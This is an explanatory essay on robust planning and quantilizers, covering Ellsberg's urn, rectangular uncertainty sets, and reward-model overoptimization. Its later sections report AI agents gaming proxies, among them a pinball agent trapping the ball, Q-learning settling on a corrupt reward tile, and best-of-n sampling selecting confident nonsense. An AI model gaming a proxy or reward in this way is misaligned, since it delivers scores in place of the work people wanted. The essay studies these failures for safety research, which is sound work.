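The philosophical case for worst-case choice starts with Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. When the prizes are equal, most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but they also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, since the first implies that it is below one third and the second that it is above. People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know.

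In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized this preference as *maxmin expected utility*. The agent has a set of probability models and scores each bet by its lowest expected utility across them. In the urn, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow". An agent following this rule picks the same bets as most people. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preference, including that the agent never dislikes hedging between two bets it ranks equally. A robust MDP applies the same rule to policies.

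Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought a softer version into macroeconomics. Their agent fears that its one reference model $q$ is wrong. Its rule is the penalty rule of Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, with $q$ as the agent's only model and the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance. The score works out as

$$-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_q\left[e^{-u/\lambda}\right]$$

For the gamble above, this equals 3 when $\lambda$ is about 13.5, so an agent with a smaller $\lambda$, and therefore a greater fear of misspecification, takes the sure option. An agent that trusts its model completely but is more averse to risk would use the same formula, so an agent's choices alone can't show whether it doubts its model or dislikes risk.

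A Bayesian objects that the worst-case rule ignores how likely the worst case is. Suppose the true chance of winning is 0.8 with probability 99% and 0.4 with probability 1%. The gamble is then worth 5.92 on average, but an agent with both models in its set takes the sure 3. Leaving out the 0.4 model would fix this, but deciding which models are plausible enough to include is itself a judgement of probability. A defender of the rule can answer that an agent with no evidence about the black balls would have to invent a prior, and that a wrong prior can do harm too.

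The Bayesian can also object that the agent doesn't stick to its plans. Suppose it has bet on "black or yellow" and then learns that the ball isn't yellow. The chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. The agent would now pay a little to swap its bet for "red or yellow", which it had ranked lower before. It could have foreseen this, because the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow. An agent with a single prior that it updates by Bayes' rule never reverses itself this way.

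### Planning one step at a time

Planning over many steps requires the worst case at each step to fit with the worst case for the whole plan. The usual method gives each state $s$ a value $v(s)$ and repeatedly applies the robust Bellman update:

$$v(s) \leftarrow \max_a \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

For each action $a$, the planner finds the probabilities $p$ in the set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ that make the result worst by shifting probability from good next states $s'$ to bad ones as far as the set allows. It then takes the action whose worst result is best. An ordinary planner does the same without searching for the worst $p$. Each pass over the states multiplies the largest remaining error in $v$ by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the error falls below 1% of its starting size within 44 passes.

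Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, credit Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) with showing that this method finds the best robust policy efficiently. Both 2005 papers assume that the uncertainty set is *rectangular*, meaning that the errors at one state don't constrain the errors at another. In their strict version of this assumption, the errors for different actions at the same state are independent too. A looser version allows those errors to be linked, but the best policy may then have to choose actions at random. This is awkward in medicine, where doctors would have to explain why they chose a treatment at random.

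To see why the update needs rectangularity, suppose the baker sells outdoors on Saturday and indoors on Sunday. Outdoors she makes £300 if it is dry and nothing if it rains, and the reverse is true indoors. She knows that the chance of rain is the same on both days and lies between 30% and 70%. Whatever that chance is, she makes £300 on average over the weekend.

The robust update takes the minimum for each day separately. It uses a 70% chance of rain on Saturday and a 30% chance on Sunday, which makes each day worth £90 and the weekend £180. No model in the baker's set combines those two chances, but if she plans this way, she would give up the weekend for a job paying £250.

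Solving the linked problem exactly can be very hard. Grand-Clément proves that, for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly for every large problem. The proof uses a network in which only one point gives a reward. The opponent can keep the agent away from that point longest by sending it on a tour through every other point, if one exists. Finding the worst case therefore determines whether there is such a tour, which is already known to be a hard problem.

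Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study sets that are closed, bounded and *convex*, meaning that they include every mixture of their members. They show that state-by-state updates give the right worst case for every choice of rewards only if such a set is rectangular. Planners therefore often assume independent errors so that they can compute the answer, even when they have reason to think the errors are linked.

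Rectangularity also stops the agent from reversing its plans, but it can make the agent ignore facts it knows. In Ellsberg's urn, a rectangular set treats the chance of yellow and the chance of red among the non-yellow balls as separate unknowns. The set therefore includes the case where every ball is red, although the agent knows that only 30 of the 90 are. This lowers the minimum chance of winning with "black or yellow" from 2/3 to 0. The agent now prefers "red or yellow" from the start and never wants to swap, but only because it ignores the fact that 60 balls would win the other bet.

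Planning for the worst plausible model may also leave an agent no reason to learn. Suppose that every second step an agent presses one of two buttons, and that one button always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. If the agent's set of models contains only the two possible arrangements, it can press a button once and then know which to use. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it can guarantee a total of 4.29, compared with 2.37 if it can't use its memory. But a convex set that contains both arrangements also contains the model in which each button gives the reward half the time. Nothing the agent remembers helps it under that model, so the best guarantee falls to 2.37. Grand-Clément shows that for every convex rectangular set, some policy that looks only at the current state has as good a guarantee as any policy with memory.

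### Ten steps that must all succeed

Worst-case assumptions made separately for each step compound over a long plan. Suppose a job has ten steps, all of which must succeed. The agent estimates that each step has a 0.9 chance of success, and allows for an error of up to 0.05 either way.

| Assumption | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Every estimate is right | 0.35 |
| Two steps have a chance of 0.85 | 0.31 |
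| All ten steps have a chance of 0.85 | 0.20 |

A rectangular planner uses the last row. If another method has a 0.25 chance of success, the rectangular planner rejects the ten-step plan, while a planner that allows for at most two bad steps accepts it. If the estimates were right, rejecting the plan lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points.

Whether 0.20 is too pessimistic depends on where the errors come from. If each range is a 95% confidence interval and the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the lower end of a 95% interval for the whole job is about 0.29. But if a single fault would lower all ten chances together, 0.20 is a realistic worst case. Assuming rectangularity exaggerates the danger when errors are independent, or when an error that hurts in one state helps in another, as with the baker's rain.

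The middle row is the set called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", in which the opponent can depart from the estimates only a limited number of times. The planner solves this case by adding to the state a count of the departures so far. Grand-Clément points out that this assumes the agent can tell when a departure has happened. But an agent that sees a step fail usually can't tell whether the step's chance of success was 0.9 or 0.85.

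### A machine and a patient

Goyal and Grand-Clement measured how much value a policy loses by being robust in two simulated problems. In the first, a machine wears out in stages, passing through eight conditions, and its owner decides at each step whether to repair it. In the second, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose of a drug for a patient whose health can take five levels or end in death. Stronger treatment earns a lower reward because it is more invasive. The researchers scaled the results so that the ordinary policy's value under the estimated model was 100, and allowed every probability to be wrong by up to 0.05, 0.07 or 0.09.

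The next table compares the ordinary policy with a robust policy for a set of the looser rectangular kind. The last column averages over 10,000 random models within the allowed error. The researchers didn't report that average for the ordinary policy in every case.

| Problem and largest error | Robust policy's loss if the estimate is right | Its gain in the worst case | Its average loss over random models |
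|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Machine, 0.07 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Machine, 0.09 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Patient, 0.05 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Patient, 0.07 | 8.7 | 7.0 | – |
| Patient, 0.09 | 10.4 | 7.2 | – |

In every row, the robust policy loses more value under the estimated model than it adds to the worst-case value. The patient problem is more worrying, because errors of only 0.05 can cut the ordinary policy's value from 100 to 46. The robust policy raises that worst case only to 52, because most of the loss comes from the bad model itself and no choice of dose avoids it.

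The ordinary policy also does better under the random models, but these are a mild test. They change each probability separately, so many of the errors offset one another. The result therefore offers little reassurance to a designer who fears that the data are wrong in one consistent direction.

Goyal and Grand-Clement suspected that rectangular sets were making the planner too cautious, so they proposed sets in which a few underlying factors, such as a patient's genetics, shape the transitions from many states. Each factor can be wrong independently of the others, and an error in one affects all the states that depend on it. In the machine problem, the robust policy for this kind of set was identical to the ordinary one. In the patient problem with errors of up to 0.09, the factor-based robust policy was worth 93 under the estimated model and averaged 74 over random models, compared with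 90 and 65 for the rectangular policy.

Grand-Clément and colleagues later proved that when rewards don't depend on the next state, as in both of these problems, a factor set gives every policy the same worst case as the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The links between states therefore make no difference to the guarantee, so these results don't show that linking the errors avoids needless caution, although they seem to.

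The sizes of the sets may explain much of the gap. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a largest error of $\tau$, the rectangular set lets the opponent change the probabilities at each state by a total of $\sqrt{SA}\,\tau$ and apply all of that change to the action the policy takes. The factor set allows a total change of only $\sqrt{S}\,\tau$ for any one action. With three doses, the rectangular opponent can change the probabilities for that action by 1.7 times as much. The comparison may therefore be better evidence about how large a set to use than about whether to link the errors.

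### Robust planning as pessimism

Although robust planning and pessimistic offline learning look like different methods, they often do the same calculation. Suppose the set lets the probabilities for an action change by a total of $\beta$, adding up increases and decreases. According to a result that Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, build on, the robust update then equals the ordinary update minus

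$$\gamma\beta\,\frac{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}{2}$$

where $v_{\max}$ and $v_{\min}$ are the values of the best and worst states. The gamble gives a quick check, with no discounting. Shifting 0.15 of probability from winning to losing changes two probabilities by 0.15 each, so $\beta$ is 0.3. Half the difference between 10 and −10 is 10. The deduction is 3, which lowers the gamble's value from 6 to the sure option's 3.

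If the agent sets $\beta$ from its records, the deduction shrinks with more tries, as in the lower-confidence-bound rule and pessimistic value iteration. But the deduction also depends on how much the possible next states differ in value. If every state is equally good, the planner deducts nothing, however little it knows about which one comes next. With a rule based only on the number of tries, the agent would avoid such actions even though the uncertainty is harmless.

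Robust planning also has a statistical guarantee. Suppose the agent builds its set of plausible models so that it contains the true model with a probability of 95%. If the true model is in the set, the policy earns at least its worst-case value, because that value is the minimum over the set. The policy therefore earns at least its worst-case value with a probability of at least 95%.

The simple formula can be more cautious than the set of models it stands for, because it allows negative probabilities. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this may let in "absurd models" and make policies needlessly conservative. Suppose an action leads to states worth 4 or 5 with equal probability, while other states that it can't reach are worth 0 and 100. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no discounting, the formula deducts 5 from the action's expected value of 4.5. The result is −0.5, which is lower than the value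 of any state.

### When the truth lies outside the set

The guarantee covers only the models in the set. A planner that allows for an error of 0.1 in the gamble's chance of winning assumes a worst case of 0.7, which makes the gamble worth 4, so it gambles. If the true chance is 0.4, which is outside the set, the guarantee of 4 doesn't hold, and the planner's regret is 5, the same as the ordinary planner's.

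A wider set would have helped there, and choosing its width is a separate problem. But if the model has the wrong form, more data make things worse by shrinking the set around the wrong answer. The drug analyst who fitted a straight line to unlimited data would end up with a set containing only that line, so planning for the worst case in it would still mean recommending the useless maximum dose.

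Rectangularity can help with this kind of error because it assumes little about how situations resemble one another. The baker who believed in a single price for bread lost money by switching between small and large loads. If she instead plans for the worst price between £1.50 and £5, she calculates that at that price she would lose £25, £50 or £75 with loads of 50, 100 or 150 loaves. She therefore brings 50 loaves and in fact earns £150.

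If her set still assumes the same price for every load, a few weeks of selling at £5 convince her that the price is always close to £5, and she goes back to bringing 150. If her set is rectangular across actions, she learns only about loads of 50 from those weeks. The worst case for larger loads stays as bad as before, so she keeps bringing 50, which happens to be best. The exaggerated caution that cost her money over the rainy weekend protects her here, because the loads don't all sell at the same price.

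This protection depends on her having to go to the market. If she could stay at home, her first worst-case calculation would compare a £25 loss with no loss, and she would never go.

A robust planner can also allow for errors in the rewards, but only in the rewards it includes. However pessimistic the baker is about prices, her plan doesn't consider her sleep, because her accounts leave it out.

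## How does a quantilizer limit costs that the agent cannot see?

When an agent fails to account for some harm, its designer may still know that people's ordinary behaviour rarely does serious harm, even if she can't list every way it might. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer relies on this knowledge. It looks for better actions than people usually take, but limits how much more likely it is than people to take any given action.

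### Choosing from the top ten

Suppose the baker has a list of 1,000 daily plans that other bakers have used, and a program ranks them by estimated profit. The base distribution is a random pick from the whole list. A maximiser takes the top plan, and a 1% quantilizer picks one of the top ten at random.

One of the plans leaves an oven on overnight with nobody there, which would burn down the bakery. The program's estimates count the saving on wages but not the fire. A random pick from the whole list starts the fire one time in 1,000. The quantilizer starts it one time in ten if the plan is among the top ten, and never otherwise. The maximiser always starts it if the plan ranks first.

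In general, let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution. A quantilizer with fraction $q$ takes that action with probability

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over. So no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. Let $c(a)$ be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the amount by which its estimated value exceeds its true value, and assume for now that this is never negative. Then

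$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

The expected hidden cost therefore rises by a factor of at most $1/q$. If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a 1% quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000.

The proof doesn't depend on what the cost is or which actions have it. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The picker will almost certainly get a good one, even if he can't tell good apples from rotten ones.

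No other rule with the same protection against hidden costs achieves a higher estimated value. A rule that keeps the expected hidden cost within $1/q$ times its ordinary level, whatever the cost turns out to be, can't make any action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour, because the whole cost might lie in that action. Estimated value is highest under this cap when the top-ranked actions get as much probability as the cap allows, which is how a quantilizer assigns it. Quantilizing is thus a kind of worst-case planning in which the uncertainty set contains every hidden cost that is small on average under ordinary behaviour.

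The cap also answers the objection that an agent that settles for a good enough result might build a maximiser to do the job. MIRI replies that building a maximiser needn't be a good way to quantilize. If people would build a dangerous maximiser in one decision out of a billion, a 1% quantilizer would do so in at most one out of ten million.

### How hard to optimise

A smaller $q$ raises the estimated value of the agent's choice but weakens the limit on hidden cost. Suppose estimated value under the base distribution follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so high estimates are progressively rarer. The top fraction $q$ then has an average estimate of $1 + \ln(1/q)$. If the expected hidden cost under the base distribution is at most $k$, the agent is guaranteed an average true value of at least

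$$1 + \ln(1/q) - \frac{k}{q}$$

This is highest at $q = k$. The table uses $k = 0.01$. Its last column shows the case where the hidden cost is unrelated to the estimate, so the top-ranked actions are no more harmful than the rest.

| $q$ | Average estimate | Guaranteed value | Value if hidden cost is unrelated to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
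| 0.001 | 7.9 | −2.1 | 7.9 |
| 0.0001 | 10.2 | −89.8 | 10.2 |

Optimising ten times too hard lowers the guarantee by 6.7, compared with 1.4 for optimising ten times too gently. Caution can lower it by at most 3.6, which happens when the agent just copies ordinary behaviour. Optimising too hard can lower it without limit, and below a $q$ of about 0.0015 the guarantee is worse than for copying. The agent cannot detect this decline from its own estimates, which rise all the way down the table.

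Optimising too hard by a factor of $m$ lowers the guarantee by $m - 1 - \ln m$, and optimising too gently by the same factor lowers it by $\ln m - 1 + 1/m$. When $m$ is 2, these losses are 0.31 and 0.19. Neither depends on $k$, and the same losses apply to a designer who sets $q$ correctly for the wrong $k$. If she thinks hidden costs average 0.01, her guarantee is 6.7 below the best available when they really average 0.1, but only 1.4 below when they really average 0.001.

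As in betting, overcommitting is worse than undercommitting only when errors are compared as factors. If $1/q$ should be 100, setting it at 150 lowers the guarantee by 0.09 and setting it at 50 lowers it by 0.19, so undercommitting is worse when both errors are the same distance from the right value. But a designer who has to guess the rate of a rare harm is more likely to be wrong by a factor of ten than by a fixed amount.

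The asymmetry also depends on the upper tail of the estimated values. If estimated value is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the guarantee is $2 - q - k/q$, which peaks at 1.8 when $q$ is 0.1. Optimising ten times harder ($q = 0.01$) or ten times more gently ($q = 1$) lowers the guarantee to 0.99. Overcommitting is relatively worse when the tail is heavier than the exponential. For example, if the average estimate grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{q}$, optimising ten times too hard lowers the guarantee from its peak by ten times as much as optimising ten times too gently.

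The guarantee assumes the worst possible distribution of the hidden cost across actions. If the cost is unrelated to the estimate, an agent that stops at $q = 0.01$ gives up value without reducing the hidden cost, as the last column shows. The worst case is still a reasonable concern because cutting a corner often raises the estimate, as it does for the baker who leaves her oven on.

LessWrong's index of posts, *Quantilization*, lists a 2023 question about why quantilizers don't also discard the top of the ranking, where the estimates are most suspect. Suppose the agent in the example with $q = 0.01$ discards the top tenth of its shortlist. If all the hidden cost lies in that tenth, the agent's value rises from 4.6 to 5.3. But the guarantee falls from 4.6 to 4.2, because the same probability is now spread over fewer actions, and the cost might lie in one of those. Trimming the top is therefore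 worthwhile only if the designer has some idea of where the estimates fail.

A theorem by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) suggests that moderate optimisation is often best, though it concerns an agent's capability and not $q$. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, they study agents that maximise a fixed score for outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designer puts an impractical amount of information into the score. Random or simple behaviour is safe, and the right limit on capability avoids catastrophe while still producing valuable outcomes. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, so only a competent one could do much damage.

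### When the estimates can also be too low

The bound so far assumes that true value never exceeds the estimate. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops that assumption. In its framework, true value is the proxy plus a hidden part that can be positive or negative. The agent has demonstrations from people, in which the hidden part lowers true value by at most $k$ on average. The reasoning is that if a teacher leaves something out of her instructions, she should demonstrate it.

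Suppose the proxy can overestimate true value without limit but underestimate it by at most $B$. The quantilizer is then guaranteed at least

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,B$$

where $U$ is the proxy. The last term is there because hidden benefits elsewhere can mask a large hidden cost among the top actions. In the exponential example with $q = 0.01$, letting $B$ be only 0.05 lowers the guarantee from 4.6 to −0.3. Ordinary behaviour still costs no more than 0.01 on balance, but small benefits from the other 99% of actions can conceal an average cost of nearly 6 in the top 1%. The best the designer can do is raise $q$ to 0.06, which guarantees 2.9.

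MIRI mentions a similar weakness in Taylor's paper: quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. A trivial choice, such as which train to catch, may have huge consequences years later. The good and bad consequences roughly cancel out in ordinary life, but a quantilizer could select more of the harmful actions than the beneficial ones. That is likely only if harmful actions tend to get high estimates. Consequences unrelated to the estimate should cancel out for a quantilizer too.

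Carey proves that a different rule gives the best guarantee under each of three assumptions.

| How far the proxy can be wrong | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Too high without limit, too low by a limited amount | Quantilizing, with a suitable $q$ |
| Too high by a limited amount, too low without limit | Maximising or imitation, whichever guarantees more |
| Too high or too low without limit | Imitation |

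In the middle row, a compromise can be worse than either extreme. Suppose the highest estimate in the exponential example is 8, and no estimate is too high by more than 5. A maximiser is guaranteed 3, and an agent that copies ordinary behaviour is guaranteed 0.99. A 1% quantilizer is guaranteed only about 0.6, because every action in its top 1% might be overrated by 5.

In the last row, any departure from ordinary behaviour is risky. An agent that departs from it must take some action more often than people do and another less often. The action it takes more often might have a huge hidden cost, which people offset by taking the other action often enough to get its huge hidden benefit.

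Carey also points out a weakness in the usual ways of combining imitation with maximisation, which add the two objectives together and look for the action with the best total. When actions are continuous, such as the exact force on a robot's joint, the probability that a person would choose any particular one is zero. An agent that always picks a single action therefore has no limit on its hidden cost, however human that action looks. A quantilizer avoids this problem because it picks at random.

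### Tests on three games and a grid

Carey built three simulated tasks in which the agent sees a proxy and the experimenter keeps a separate true score. To make a quantilizer, he ranked recordings of human play by their proxy score, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to imitate it. He compared fractions of 50%, 25%, 10% and 1% with plain imitation and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy, using five training runs for each quantilizer.

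| Task | True aim | Proxy | Recordings | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the finish quickly | Position to the right | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Keep hopping forward | Forward lean at the ankle | About 3,800 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score points without trapping the ball | Points | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

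The quantilizers beat the maximiser on the true score in all three tasks, but only the 1% quantilizer for the hopper was substantially better than imitation. The hopper quantilizers with larger fractions barely improved on imitation, and the quantilizers in the other two tasks did somewhat worse than imitation.

The theory predicted a different pattern. Its guarantee applies only to pinball, because trapping the ball can only lower the true score. The hopper probably suited quantilizers because people who leaned forward more also tended to hop better, so ranking by lean selected better recordings. In pinball, even the proxy score, which the quantilizers were meant to raise, showed no clear upward trend as the fraction shrank.

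A shortage of data may be part of the reason. The top 1% is about 38 recordings for the hopper, nine for the car and four for pinball, and a network trained on four games is unlikely to reproduce the distribution in the theorem. Carey also notes that the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, while the trained network only approximates one. The experiments are therefore good evidence that maximisers exploit bad proxies, but they only weakly support the extra effort of quantilizing when imitation is available.

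Tom Everitt and colleagues ran an earlier, simpler test in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). An agent moves around a grid where one, two or four goal tiles give a reward of 0.9 each. A corrupt tile shows a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent's observed reward was similar to Q-learning's, but its true reward was much higher and varied more between runs.

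An agent that picks at random among four goals and the corrupt tile would observe an average reward of 0.92 but earn a true average of 0.72. With only one goal, the true average would fall to 0.45. The best setting also depended on the number of goals, which a designer might not know in advance.

### Is ordinary behaviour safe, and where does it come from?

All this protection comes from the base distribution. If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster in one decision in a hundred, the bound for a 1% quantilizer allows a disaster every time. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate its expected error.

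People's recorded behaviour is the obvious source for a quantilizer's base distribution, but a model of that behaviour could be too accurate. If it could predict almost exactly what a given baker would do on a given morning, it would put nearly all the probability on one plan, and the quantilizer would have almost no alternatives to choose from. Pooling data from many bakers avoids this, as would using a distribution over the ideas that one baker might have thought of first.

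A model that predicts people badly is more dangerous. Suppose that once in 10,000 decisions a learned imitator does something no person would do, and that these mistakes get high estimates. A 1% quantilizer could then make them once in 100 decisions. The designer therefore has to trust the model's rare outputs, which she has had the least chance to check.

The cap also limits good actions. If people find the solution to a problem once in a billion attempts, a 1% quantilizer finds it at most once in ten million. So it is much better suited to doing ordinary tasks well than to making discoveries that people almost never make. Taylor's paper suggests a partial remedy, which MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization. The designer picks a restricted domain and requires the agent to have little impact only there.

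### Many small decisions

The factor of $1/q$ applies to one decision. Over $N$ separate decisions, a particular sequence of actions can become up to $(1/q)^N$ times as likely. Suppose a program decides each minute whether to buy or sell one share, and ordinary traders do each half the time. A 50% quantilizer always takes whichever looks better. After 20 minutes, it has followed one sequence out of about a million. If that sequence set off a market crash, ordinary trading would cause the crash about once in a million runs, and the quantilizer could cause it every time.

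This matters only when the harm comes from a combination of actions. If the decisions are independent and their hidden harms add up, the total still rises by a factor of at most $1/q$, however many decisions there are.

An agent can keep the stronger guarantee by quantilizing once over whole policies. It then chooses from the top 1% of complete plans, and no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely. But this gives up most of the gain. Suppose an agent makes 20 independent decisions, each with the exponential estimates used earlier. Ordinary behaviour has an average total estimate of 20. Quantilizing each decision at 1% raises that to 112, while quantilizing the whole sequence at 1% raises it only to about 34. The second figure is much lower because ordinary behaviour very rarely produces high estimates in all 20 decisions at once, and only one sequence in $10^{40}$ has every action in the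 top 1%.

LessWrong also lists two 2018 posts by Vanessa Kosoy, who worked out a compromise for MDPs. It assumes that hidden costs attach to individual states and add up over time. Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less, and let $\sigma$ be the ordinary policy. If hidden costs average at most $k$ under $\sigma$, the agent picks the policy that maximises

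$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - k \max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

where $R$ is the estimated reward. The ratio is how many times more often the agent visits a state than ordinary behaviour would, so it plays the part of $1/q$. Kosoy proved that, with the usual discounting, a computer can find the best such policy in polynomial time, and that this policy needs to look only at the current state. Quantilizing over many steps is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. The assumption about costs fails for the share-trading program, though, unless each state includes the full record of past trades.

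### Is a quantilizer just a maximiser with a short message?

One critic argued in 2021 that a $q$-quantilizer is practically equivalent to a maximiser whose output is limited to about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. This limit is less than seven bits when $q$ is 1% and about 20 bits when $q$ is one in a million.

If strategies are drawn at random from the base distribution and listed, at least one of the first few hundred is almost certain to be in the top 1%. The maximiser can name its position in the list with a short message, so it needs only slightly more than seven bits to match the quantilizer's score. Conversely, if only a hundred short messages are possible and all are equally likely, the best one is the top 1%, and a 1% quantilizer will choose it. Researchers at MIRI had already considered restricting an AI system's output and found it unsatisfactory, so the critic concluded that quantilizers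 fail too.

The two agents are equivalent in how well they score on their goal, but whether they are equally safe depends on what the messages mean. If the message is a position in a list of things people might do, choosing the best of $n$ entries makes no action more than $n$ times as likely, so this maximiser has much the same protection as a quantilizer. This is best-of-$n$ sampling, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes conditions under which true reward rises and then falls as this selection gets stronger. If the message is a short computer program, the maximiser is choosing from a very different distribution, and nobody has reason to think random programs are safe. So the critic is right that limiting the amount of optimisation isn't enough, and the safety has to come from the base distribution.

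### Similar rules elsewhere

Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch reached a similar idea in *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models* (2017) while trying to fix errors in world models. They trained models of a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target or push an object to it. When a planner searched freely for the best sequence of actions, it exploited the mistakes in some of the models, finding plans in which the object moved without being touched or the arm passed through it.

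To prevent this, the researchers trained a second network to generate action sequences like those in the data, and let the planner choose only among these. In tests on 100 random targets for each task, this planner came closest to the targets, and its predictions were the most accurate.

This only partly resembles quantilization, though Carey calls it an independent rediscovery. A quantilizer draws at random from a top fraction of actions, which caps how much more likely any action becomes. The planner instead maximises among familiar actions, so it has no such cap. By Carey's theorem, a planner that picks one action from a continuous range has no guarantee against hidden costs. This planner did well because its model was accurate for familiar actions, but it would still have ignored any cost missing from the reward.

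Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, deal with missing costs more directly. They call a score a proxy if it correlates with true reward under a base policy. In their traffic example, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys when cars drive as people do, but the correlation breaks down when an agent maximises speed. They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward for an agent that is penalised for departing from the base policy. The penalty can be smaller when the correlation is stronger.

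Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence. If $w$ is the number of times more likely the agent makes something than the base policy does, this divergence is the average of $(w-1)^2$ under the base policy. By a standard inequality, expected hidden cost rises by at most

$$\sqrt{\chi^2} \times \text{the standard deviation of hidden cost under the base policy}$$

A 1% quantilizer has a divergence of 99, so its expected hidden cost rises by at most about ten standard deviations. This limit is tighter than the $1/q$ bound when costs are small and spread widely. For example, if costs average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the limit is 0.21, compared with 1 from the $1/q$ bound. The $1/q$ bound is tighter for a disaster that happens once in a million decisions. The standard deviation is then 0.001, so the new limit allows a disaster once in a hundred decisions, whereas the $1/q$ bound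 allows one in 10,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues also measure an agent's departure from the base policy by the states it reaches, as Kosoy does, because small changes in actions can add up to a very different outcome. They tested this on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and training a language model on human feedback. In all four, penalising unusual states led to higher true reward than the common practice of penalising unusual actions. The agents could also improve on the base policy, which most of Carey's quantilizers failed to do.

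A quantilizer is simple to run when $q$ is moderate. If $q$ is 1%, the agent can draw a few hundred actions from the base distribution, rank them and pick at random from the top few. If $q$ is one in a billion, it would need billions of draws. In practice it would have to search for good actions instead, and an ordinary search doesn't sample them in the right proportions. Training a network to quantilize directly is also difficult, because the designer can't score it on costs she doesn't know about. An author at Forethought, a research organisation, writes that how to train a quantilizer is "an open problem".

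## What happens when people and language models act on flawed estimates?

Quantilizers are hard to build, but AI developers already use a similar method. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers to a request and a program keeps the one that a *reward model* scores highest. A reward model is a network trained on comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer, so its score is a proxy for quality. Setting n = 1 is the fallback, because the score then has no effect. As n increases, the system acts more strongly on the score.

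### Too many answers to choose from

Suppose a reward model ranks answers correctly, except that the 5% it scores highest are confident nonsense with a true value of 0. Let every other answer have a true value equal to its place in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 0.95. If we sample $n$ answers at random and choose the one with the highest score, its average true value is $\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}$.

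| Answers to choose from | Average true value | Chance of picking a worthless answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.62 | 19% |
| 16 | 0.39 | 56% |
| 64 | 0.04 | 96% |

True value peaks when there are four answers to choose from, while the reward model's score keeps rising as more are added. Choosing from four times as many answers lowers true value by 0.23 from its peak, and choosing from a quarter as many lowers it by 0.17.

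In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in real language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. They used both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher.

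Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised system's answers and the original model's, a measure of how far the system has moved. For best-of-n, $d^2 = \ln n - (n-1)/n$. The gain in true score closely followed

$$d(\alpha - \beta d) \;\text{ for best-of-n,} \qquad d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) \;\text{ for reinforcement learning,}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

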